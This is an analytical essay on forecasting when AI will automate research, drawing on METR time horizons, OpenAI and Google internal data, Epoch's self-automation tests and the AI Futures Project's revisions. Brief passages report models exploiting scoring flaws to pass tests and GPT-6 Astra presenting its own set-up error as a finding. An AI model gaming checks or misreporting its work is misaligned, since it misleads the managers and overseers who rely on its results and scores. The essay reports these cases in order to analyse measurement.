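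Kinniment and colleagues look at this more directly in METR's update of 20 November 2026, and in its full title they describe the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

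METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now rate as "borderline above the bar" at designing them, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both can be true if the bar marks a competent attempt and a useful design is one that METR would actually run. A forecast then depends on which measure it uses, because the number of useful designs shows no ability and no trend, while the quality of the attempts has improved noticeably in a year and the ability may be close to being useful.

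Two tasks are weak evidence for either view. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. It may also take months to see whether a research direction was a good choice, so companies cannot easily train models by rewarding good choices. This is a reason to expect models' judgement to lag behind their coding, though it doesn't indicate by how much.

Even on checkable tasks, a pass may not show the ability the test was meant to measure, because a model can exploit a flaw in the scoring. Longer tasks give it more opportunities to do this and give reviewers more to read. Any exploits that METR's checks miss would lengthen the measured horizon. If, hypothetically, a fifth of a model's passes at every task length were illegitimate, a measured 50% horizon of 40 hours with a slope of 0.6 would correspond to a true horizon of about 17 hours. That is 1.2 doublings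 shorter, or a little over four months of progress at the recent rate. If cheating became more common as tasks got longer, the error would grow as models advanced, making the measured trend too steep.

### What OpenAI and Google see in use

AI companies can see how their models perform on real work, and OpenAI has published more about this than its rivals. In September it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

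The results look more modest without human direction. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often agents finish researchers' tasks unaided. EconoTimes gives the main figures.

| Estimated human effort | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second kind as core software engineering. Serving code can be tested, so the agents' weakness is not confined to questions of taste. They may have failed so often because the code has to fit into a large existing system.

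Naam used these data, and figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts that rely on it are badly misleading. For models of the same strength, he found that METR's trend implied a horizon at 80% success 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the factors were 111 and 114, respectively.

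The long horizons in the first comparison are METR horizons estimated from models' ECI scores, not measured by METR. For the best model available on 1 September, the estimated 80% horizon is 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

OpenAI's published percentages roughly confirm the 12-minute figure. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two bands, METR's logistic formula matches both October results with a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The fit is crude because two points can't test a curve and 16 minutes lies far below either band. But OpenAI also reported, according to Newsroom America, that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier and more checkable tasks in METR's original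 suite. So there is a gap between the two kinds of task, but its size is still uncertain.

The other side of the ratio looks less certain. METR's November estimate of GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours. If its 80% horizon is about a tenth as long, as in the earlier hypothetical example, it is four hours. That is well below 26.7 hours but still about 20 times the internal figure. METR has also found that reasonable changes to its curve can double an 80% horizon, so these figures are imprecise. Errors of that size could change Naam's ratios considerably but could not eliminate the gap.

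Naam answers three objections from critics. One is that the ECI is a poor way to estimate METR's hours, which the check above partly supports. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. If so, the gap at the leading company could be smaller than at the other two. Naam has little data on Anthropic because the company has not published comparable figures, which he criticises.

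The remaining objection is that researchers sometimes give an agent a task that nobody could finish as described, because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. Such impossible tasks limit the success rate, which matters more than it may seem because an 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to that limit. The imaginary model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 71 minutes. If 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, its 80% horizon falls to seven minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only to 6.6 hours. If more than 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon, however capable it is. METR's tasks go through checks that everyday requests do not, so impossible requests probably explain some of the gap at 80%.

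Comparing the figures at 50% success avoids most of this problem. OpenAI's internal figure is then about 2.2 hours, while METR's figure for a model from the same company is 40 hours, still about 18 times as long.

METR and OpenAI may also be counting the hours of different kinds of worker. METR times people who are new to a project. Lewis notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as such newcomers on tasks taken from the upkeep of METR's code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know their own systems, a two-hour task there might take a newcomer 20 hours, and most of the 18-fold gap would be a difference in units. The gap would then be much weaker evidence against METR's measurements, but the milestone would be no closer. A company that wants to replace its staff has to replace people who know the systems, so a forecast in METR's hours needs a longer required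 horizon.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI tested models on tasks drawn from jobs its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The tasks fall into five categories, and the model has to find the context it needs and use the right tools. Each task's rubric lists what a human employee's work would have to get right, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

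In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't put AI 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows what the remaining requirements can involve. In a pilot experiment, it set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The set-up error was small, but the error in the conclusion was serious and would have misled a manager who read only that part.

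Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a problem for automated research, where a model must recognise the better of two results without asking anyone.

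The two leading models are roughly level on the ECI, but the quality of their work differed by 17 points. OpenAI's new model scored no higher than its predecessor had in October, although it did better on the index. Anthropic's score rose from 65% to 82% between the same two rounds. An index that combines dozens of benchmarks can show the general direction of progress over years and still be a poor guide to which of two models is ready for a given job.

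Part of the reason no model reached employee standard is how Epoch chose the tasks. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a test drops each task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones AI can't do. Epoch is also one small organisation, and it judges models by its house style as well as by accuracy. In one case, Fable 5.1 lost marks for a cluttered graphic where an Epoch designer had drawn a simple chart.

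Still, the test shows how models can improve quickly without replacing many people. Hong and colleagues note that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if a person had submitted it. Someone has to find and fix the mistakes, so going from 65% to 82% saves editing time, but the editor is still needed until the score reaches 100%. A steady rise in quality can therefore lead a company to suddenly hand over much more work, as has already happened with the charts.

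### A constant lag or a widening gap

If real-work horizons are shorter than benchmark horizons by a fixed factor g, and both double every d months, the gap only delays the milestone, by d × log₂(g) months.

| Gap between benchmark and real work | Doublings | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-fold (OpenAI, 50% success) | 4.2 | 15 months | 29 months |
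| 33-fold (Naam, OpenAI, 80%) | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 41-fold (Naam, Google, 80%) | 5.4 | 19 months | 38 months |
| 133-fold (Naam, best model against OpenAI, 80%) | 7.1 | 25 months | 49 months |

At the recent rate, METR's trend reaches a one-year horizon in the middle of 2028. A constant 33-fold gap would delay that to about the start of 2030. That 18-month delay changes very little for someone in their twenties wondering about the next forty years.

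METR's other work gives this reading some support. In fields outside software, it found that time horizons varied widely in length but grew exponentially in much the same way. Horizons at 50% and 80% reliability have also followed similar trends, which suggests that requiring more reliability shortens the horizon without slowing its growth.

Naam argues that the gap is widening. He finds that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. OpenAI's figures for March and October also support his argument, but how strongly depends on the success rate. Fitting METR's formula to the figures for both months gives these horizons.

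| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time | One-year horizon, if the growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months | Late 2030 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | About 2046 |

At 50% success, OpenAI's agents are improving more slowly than METR's chart suggests, but still faster than METR's original seven-month trend. At 80% success, they have barely improved, and the same calculation pushes the date back by about 16 years. The 80% estimate is much weaker because it extends the curve far below the shortest tasks in the data, and because a few impossible requests could lower the measured performance. Neither estimate accounts for AI speeding up its own development.

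OpenAI warns that the figures don't isolate changes in capability, since researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. As agents improve, people tend to trust them with harder and vaguer work, including work that takes no longer than before. Success rates would then rise more slowly than ability, and a constant lag would look like a widening gap. Success rates could also rise faster than ability if researchers have learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

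Which row matters depends on how the work is organised. An agent that fails half the time is still useful to a researcher who can quickly check its output and run it again. But when an AI runs a laboratory unattended, each step builds on the last, so errors accumulate, and even the 80% row may overstate progress. If that row is roughly right, adding a fixed number of months to METR's line won't correct it, because each doubling on the benchmark brings only about a fifth of a doubling in dependable work.

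## Why forecasters who see the same data give different dates

In November 2026, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo expected AI to be able to replace an AI company's researchers in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median date for full automation was still 2040, though all three could see the same public charts. Many other published forecasts are older than METR's November assessment of Anthropic and may be out of date.

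Two of the forecasts below come from groups. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports a result from a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in December 2024 and published it in 2026. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes the AI Futures Project's model, cites a figure that combines forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and Manifold, a prediction market.

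| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | November 2026 |
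| Ege Erdil | Full automation | 50% by 2040 | November 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | SAR | 50% before 2029 | August 2026 |
| Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | By June 2026 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research | Just under 30% by the end of 2028, 50% by early 2031 | Spring 2026 |
| Lifland | Automated Coder (AC) | 50% by mid-2030 | April 2026 |
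| Metaculus and Manifold combined | AGI | 50% by 2030 | December 2025 |
| AI Impacts survey | AI solves an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median about 2054 | December 2024 |

AI reached the milestone in the last row in September 2026. The table leaves out LEAP, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, because the LEAP forecasts that Todd reports concern nearer things, such as test scores and company revenue. (Superforecasters are people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events.)

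### What happens after the milestone

Some of these forecasters disagree less than their dates suggest. Alexander's 2034 is for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His median estimate is that it will take another ten years for AI to actually do half of them, because companies have to adopt it and regulators have to allow it. That makes roughly 2044, although medians don't add up exactly. If Erdil's 2040 is for work that AI actually does, Alexander expects automation later than Erdil does.

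Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that among people who worry little about extinction, many now expect AGI very soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. She suggests a question to bring this out. If AI in 2028 can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft, how many years of progress, at the old human pace, would those fields make in each calendar year? Two people who agree on when AGI will arrive could answer "two" and "a hundred", and so disagree about what happens afterwards.

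Alexander is very unsure how long after AGI there will be an AI able to produce a century of technology in a year. He gives a 25% chance that it will happen within two years and a 25% chance that it will take more than 50. Mowshowitz lists six things that people may mean by a timeline, including the time until AI has a given ability, until the point of no return and until everyone is dead.

### Starting beliefs

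New data can move two reasonable people's estimates in opposite directions. Suppose AI progress could be slow, fast or explosive, and the chance of some milestone by 2028 would be 0%, 20% or 80% respectively. Ann gives these scenarios probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%, so she puts the overall chance of the milestone at 48%. Ben gives them 70%, 25% and 5%, so he puts it at 9%. If the data then show clearly that progress is fast, both should move to 20%, which lowers Ann's estimate and raises Ben's. Real data are rarely that clear, so their estimates would probably still differ.

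In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt found that AI time horizons were doubling much faster than their historical rate, yet he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. He had thought even faster progress in 2025 was quite plausible, and it hadn't happened. He saw a reasonable case that the same data raised the chance of automation by 2033, because the trend now looked more dependable, but he judged that the absence of faster progress outweighed this.

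Forecasters also differ in how much they trust their models. When the AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025, Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He also moved the 90th percentile, the date by which he was 90% confident of arrival, from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo felt an Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, but he trusted the model more than that feeling and mostly adopted its output.

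### One model with different settings

The AI Futures Model has three stages. The first estimates when AI will be able to do all of a company's coding, originally by extending METR's time-horizon trend. The projected trend slows if money, chips or staff grow more slowly, and speeds up if AI accelerates research or long tasks turn out to need little extra skill. The second stage estimates how long AI will take to match the research taste of the best human researcher. The third simulates AI improving itself without human researchers. If its research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find, each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before. Otherwise the process slows until more chips arrive. The forecasters took some of the model's inputs from data and guessed the others.

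In August 2026 they added coding uplift, the number of times faster engineers write software with AI, as another way to date the first stage. A simplified version needs only three numbers:

months until AC = d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Here U is today's coding uplift, U* is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide, and d is the number of months it takes for uplift minus one to double. (The formula subtracts one because an uplift of one means that AI is no help.) Kokotajlo's median guesses were 2 for U, 20 for U* and five months for d. With those guesses, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which is log₂19, or about 4.2 doublings, and takes 21 months. Changing one number at a time gives these dates.

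| Setting | Months from August 2026 | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's guesses | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

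The forecast date moves by more than two and a half years depending on the estimate of how much AI helps programmers today, which nobody has measured well. The uplift required for a milestone is much more speculative, but it affects the date less over this range. For time horizons, by contrast, METR measures today's value, but forecasters have to guess the value that a milestone requires.

A spring 2026 revision changed both the expected rate of progress and the capability required. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters shortened their estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and Kokotajlo reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder (AC) needs from three years to one. The median dates for AC moved about a year and a half earlier. A simple extrapolation from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon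 gives nearly the same shift, reaching the milestone in 49 months with the old settings and 31 with the new ones. The faster rate alone would have shortened the forecast by 11 months, and the lower requirement alone by nine. The full model includes many more factors, so the close match is partly luck.

A model's structure can affect its forecast more than any of its settings. The December 2025 model's median date for full coding automation was three to five years later than its predecessor's, though the milestone and the forecasters were nearly the same. The forecasters attributed the shift mostly to better modelling of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. They said these modelling changes had altered their views more than any new evidence had.

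### Feedback and deliberate slowdowns

Alexander mostly adopts the AI Futures Project's dates but prefers Lifland's to Kokotajlo's. This is partly because Kokotajlo's dates seem to depend on a long argument that a shortage of chips won't slow the discovery of better methods, and Alexander says he can't entirely follow it. The disagreement is about how much AI progress speeds up further AI progress, and a longer chart of past progress would not settle it.

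METR's assessment of Anthropic concerns AI that automates AI research, but *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects to a later step. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may automate AI research soon, but they expect it to need data from other fields before it can outdo the top experts in all of them, and collecting that data takes time. METR did not study that step, so its findings give these people little reason to change their minds. Tadepalli seems right about this. METR's evidence bears much more directly on the project's forecast for SAR than on its 35–65% for TED-AI.

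Tadepalli also doubts that AI speeds up researchers as much as some calculations assume, and tests this with OpenAI's survey, in which the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the best AI. If that trade leaves research going at the same speed, then with Greenblatt's exponents the uplift L satisfies

L^0.55 × 0.7^0.45 = 1

which gives an L of about 1.3. An uplift of seven, a figure Tadepalli had used earlier, would mean that a company should rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than its best AI. The answers measure only the gain over GPT-5.2, an older model, so the gain over having no AI must be larger. Even so, 1.3 is a long way from seven.

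Six months earlier, Google's public models were well behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Tadepalli had stopped counting it as a leading company. By November, its new Gemini models were scoring near the top. This also suggests that better internal AI was not yet the main cause of progress, since a company with weaker internal AI should then have fallen further behind. But Google also has a great many chips, which could have made up for weaker AI, and its rivals may still have a large lead in unreleased models.

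Forecasters also differ over whether to include a deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its forecasters had not agreed on this until August 2026, so their earlier dates were not quite comparable with each other. A prediction market pays out on what actually happens, including any slowdown. Suppose SAR has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody intervenes, and there is a 25% chance that governments or companies will delay it beyond then. The chance that it actually arrives by then is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%. Two people with these same beliefs could publish different numbers, 60% if they leave out the possible delay and 45% if they include it.

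### How the biological anchors forecast went wrong

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI and when a company would be able to afford it. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about 10²³ operations. For AGI, she used a weighted average of several guesses. Some were based on the computing power of the human brain. Another, about 10⁴⁵ operations, was the total computation in the brains of every animal in evolutionary history. Her median date was about 2050.

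According to Scott Alexander's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of this has held up. Companies built data centres about as fast as Cotra expected, and AI improved as its effective compute grew. The guesses about the brain, which critics attacked most, mattered little, because keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the answer.

Cotra's largest error was assuming that training methods would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Correcting this and some smaller errors raises the annual growth in effective compute from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold, which shortens the time needed to multiply it by 10¹² from 22 years to 12. Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model in 2023 to include feedback from automation, and got a median of 2043. When John Crox put the corrected growth rates into Davidson's version, he got 2030.

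Cotra's 30% came mainly from one study of image recognition. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers can make progress more easily on a narrow test than on transformative AI. Later research found that the rate varies about tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy task. Even the unadjusted 68% would have been far too low.

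She had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. But she used a single value for it where a range would have been better, and the final forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now common. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, pointed out the overconfidence two years later.

### Deference, selection and respectable dates

One critic of Alexander's review suspects that social pressure had largely settled Cotra's answer. In 2020, a date around 2050 sounded bold but respectable, and 2030 might have sounded absurd. On this view, if she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have chosen other inputs that kept the answer reasonable, without intending to deceive anyone. As evidence, the critic notes that Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022 and attributed the change more to thinking and talking with people than to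 events. She gave about five reasons, none of which was simply that methods were improving faster, so the model could have produced an earlier date from the start.

Alexander answers that hers was the only usable study of algorithmic progress at the time, so she had little choice about that input, and that most of her other inputs were about right. I think this is enough to explain the size of the error. Some pressure may still have influenced the decision to round the rate down, but we can't separate the two explanations from one case.

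The evidence of deference is better, because forecasters admit to it. Alexander says he sides with Lifland partly for "cowardly Outside View reasons", meaning he gives weight to what other sensible people think. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months for coding uplift, but Kokotajlo used five, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought it was longer. In the simplified model, that choice moves the forecast date by six months.

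Forecasters sensibly learn from well-informed colleagues, but this makes their agreement less informative. If n forecasters have equally large errors, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.6, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasters, but it is probably high among people who read the same blogs, use the same METR chart and adjust towards each other's numbers.

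Self-selection makes this worse. Lifland worries that AI safety attracts people who already expect AI soon. The same worry applies to forecasting, since someone who expects AGI in 2100 has little reason to update a model of it every quarter. AI companies also attract people who expect AGI soon. But the people outside these groups are often no better guides, because most AI experts don't seem to have thought much about when AGI will arrive, according to the AI Futures Project's forecasters.

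The reaction to METR's November assessment has more than one plausible social explanation. Tadepalli calls people's changes of mind "suspiciously asymmetric" and describes some who wrote that the results made them feel physically ill. Such fear could make a community overreact. Mowshowitz thinks that a few people are overreacting but most are finally accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. If he is right, the more respectable dates people gave previously were biased.

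Researchers have directly measured only one of these influences, the wording of the question. In the 2023 survey of AI academics, some people estimated the probability of a milestone by a given year, and others estimated the year by which the milestone would reach a given probability. The two groups' answers differed greatly, though anyone with a settled view should give matching answers to both questions. A respondent whose date depends on the form of the question probably has no firm date in mind, so survey medians deserve less weight than the number of respondents suggests.

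### Whose forecasts have held up

Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
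|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
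| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054. Todd: 7% chance by December 2027 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still much too low. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he wasn't sure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

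Cotra later said that she had made a similar compromise in January 2026. She expected the longest 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. METR's November estimate was about a working week, which is right at that 40-hour threshold.

*AI 2027* came closer than most forecasts, though many readers had considered it extreme. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the figure to about 75%. They were grading their own forecast, and the figure depends on how they chose to do it. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% from the start. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic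 was earning about $65 billion.

These results are good evidence against forecasters who assumed that the old, slower trend would return, but weaker evidence about who can predict when transformative AI will arrive. Several of the misses share a cause, the acceleration that began in 2024, so the table contains fewer independent tests than rows. Anyone who predicted faster progress would have done well on most of them, even for bad reasons.

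The quantities in the table also test only one judgement behind a long-range date, the rate of progress. They don't test how much ability a milestone requires, whether AI research will keep accelerating, or how long the world will take to change afterwards. If Naam is right about OpenAI's internal data, someone could have predicted METR's chart perfectly and still been badly wrong about the length of task AI can reliably finish inside a company.

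The researchers' error about mathematics is the hardest to explain away, because they expected to wait about 30 years and waited less than two. Mathematics suits AI training unusually well, so their other waiting times shouldn't all be divided by 15, but the error is a strong reason not to reassure anyone with the late dates in researcher surveys. Company leaders have been too optimistic in forecasts over months, and nobody knows whether they are off by the same factor over years. If they are, a prediction of AGI in two years would mean two to six years.

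A few people tried to predict decades ahead when AGI would arrive, mostly by comparing computers with the brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project's forecasters consider this a surprisingly good record compared with what most people at the time would have said. But Moravec's first date was wrong, and it is too early to judge the other three predictions.

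## What evidence should change a forecast

Track records build up slowly, so forecasters have to decide what to make of each new result long before anyone knows whether their dates were right. Probability theory has a rule for this. A result supports one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it was more probable under the first than under the second. Statisticians call the ratio of those two probabilities the likelihood ratio, and use it like this:

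odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a new model gets a score that was twice as likely under fast AI progress as under slow progress. That score doubles the odds of fast progress. Someone who thought the two equally likely should go from 50% (odds of 1 to 1) to 67% (2 to 1). Someone who was 95% sure of fast progress (19 to 1) should go only to 97% (38 to 1), because that person already expected fast results.

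If a result is about equally likely under short and long timelines, it shouldn't change anyone's forecast, however impressive it is. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. But it points out that someone can also have a long timeline because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI, and gives Ege Erdil as an example. In his view, high scores are about equally likely whether full automation is near or far, so a record on FrontierMath gives him little reason to change his forecast.

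### Two doubling times and one measurement

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Nine months later, the best model should have a horizon of about 57 hours (12 × 2^(9/4)) if horizons double every four months, or about 29 hours (12 × 2^(9/7)) if they double every seven.

How well one measurement can distinguish these depends on its error. This section assumes that errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one doubling, so that about two-thirds of measurements fall between half and twice the true value. That spread is realistic, since Cotra's 95% interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, implies a standard deviation of 0.93 doublings, and the systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3, is 1.2 doublings.

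The two predictions are 0.96 doublings apart, and their midpoint on the logarithmic scale is 41 hours. With an error of one doubling, the likelihood ratio is e^(0.96k), where k is the number of doublings by which the measured horizon exceeds 41 hours.

| Measured horizon | Likelihood ratio, 4 months against 7 | Chance of 4-month doubling, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 0.37 | 27% |
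| 29 hours | 0.63 | 39% |
| 40 hours | 0.97 | 49% |
| 57 hours | 1.6 | 61% |
| 80 hours | 2.5 | 72% |

METR's November figure was about a working week, almost exactly halfway between the two rates' predictions, so on its own it doesn't help in choosing between them. Even a reading of 57 hours, which the faster rate predicts, would only raise that rate's probability from 50% to 61%. The table also treats the starting figure of 12 hours as exact. If that figure has an independent error of the same size, the likelihood ratio for 57 hours falls from 1.6 to about 1.3.

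Weak results can add up to strong evidence, because the likelihood ratios of independent results multiply. Five independent readings of 57 hours would favour the faster rate by about 10 to 1. Five models tested on the same tasks would not count as five independent readings, since a flaw in the tasks could affect all of them. Waiting also helps, because the two predictions move apart by about a tenth of a doubling each month. After 18 months, a single reading matching the faster prediction would favour it by 6.4 to 1, as much as four independent readings after nine months. Forecasters also have more than two data points. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, uses many models and excludes a doubling time of seven months, even though each model's horizon is uncertain.

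The February and November figures also come from different sets of tasks. A rise from 12 hours to 40 in nine months is one doubling every 5.2 months, slower than the 3.6 months reported with the November update. The change of tasks could explain the difference. If the new tasks give readings 30% lower than the old ones, 40 hours on the new set is equivalent to 57 on the old. A shift of that size would not be unusual, since the horizon measured for the same model, GPT-5, rose by 55% when METR changed its tasks in January.

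METR had little choice about changing its task set. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. According to a METR progress report (2026), the strongest models had nearly saturated the larger set too by February. The Decoder reported in the spring that only five of the 228 tasks in that set would take a person 16 hours or longer. The cleanest way to measure growth across such a change is to score the same models on both sets.

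### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts four times in less than a year and explained its reasons each time.

| Revision | Change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2025 | Model's median for full coding automation 3 to 5 years later | Better modelling of how AI speeds up research |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder (AC): Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, and Claude Opus 4.6 |
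| 16 August 2026 | AC: Kokotajlo to November 2027, Lifland to January 2030 | New methods based on coding uplift and revenue |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): Kokotajlo from 50% before 2029 to likely in 2027, with his colleagues agreeing | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

New results accounted for little of the December revision. The AI Futures Project attributed about two years of the five-year difference between its old and new models to reducing the effect of AI on research before it can do all the coding, partly because the old model had a bug and ignored diminishing returns. Slower projected growth in chips and staff added about a year, and counting the computing power needed for experiments added another. The last year came from updated estimates, with only 0.6 years of it due to AI's 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the old model projected. Correcting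 a faulty model is a good reason to change a forecast, but it was a mistake to read this change as news that AI had slowed down.

Kokotajlo also wrote in December that he had private information and expected his next update to be towards shorter timelines. He kept his median where it was. But a forecaster who expects to move in a particular direction should usually make some of the move immediately, because today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster expects to hold after hearing the news. (This holds exactly for probabilities but only roughly for medians.)

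In April he did move his forecast earlier. The AI Futures Project gave several reasons, including METR's new task set, results from more models and the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had reached an annualised $2.5 billion within nine months of release. The long trend since 2023 supported a faster doubling time. Opus 4.6's horizon added little to that support, because the model came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, when doubling times of four and seven months still predicted similar horizons of 8.2 and 6.8 hours. With the same error as before, a measurement of 12 hours favours the four-month doubling time by only 1.2 to 1.

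Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an AC would need, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This was the least secure part of the revision. It is legitimate to lower the requirement if a model is more useful than its horizon suggests, but the same release had already raised the starting point and supported the faster trend, so he risked counting one surprise three times.

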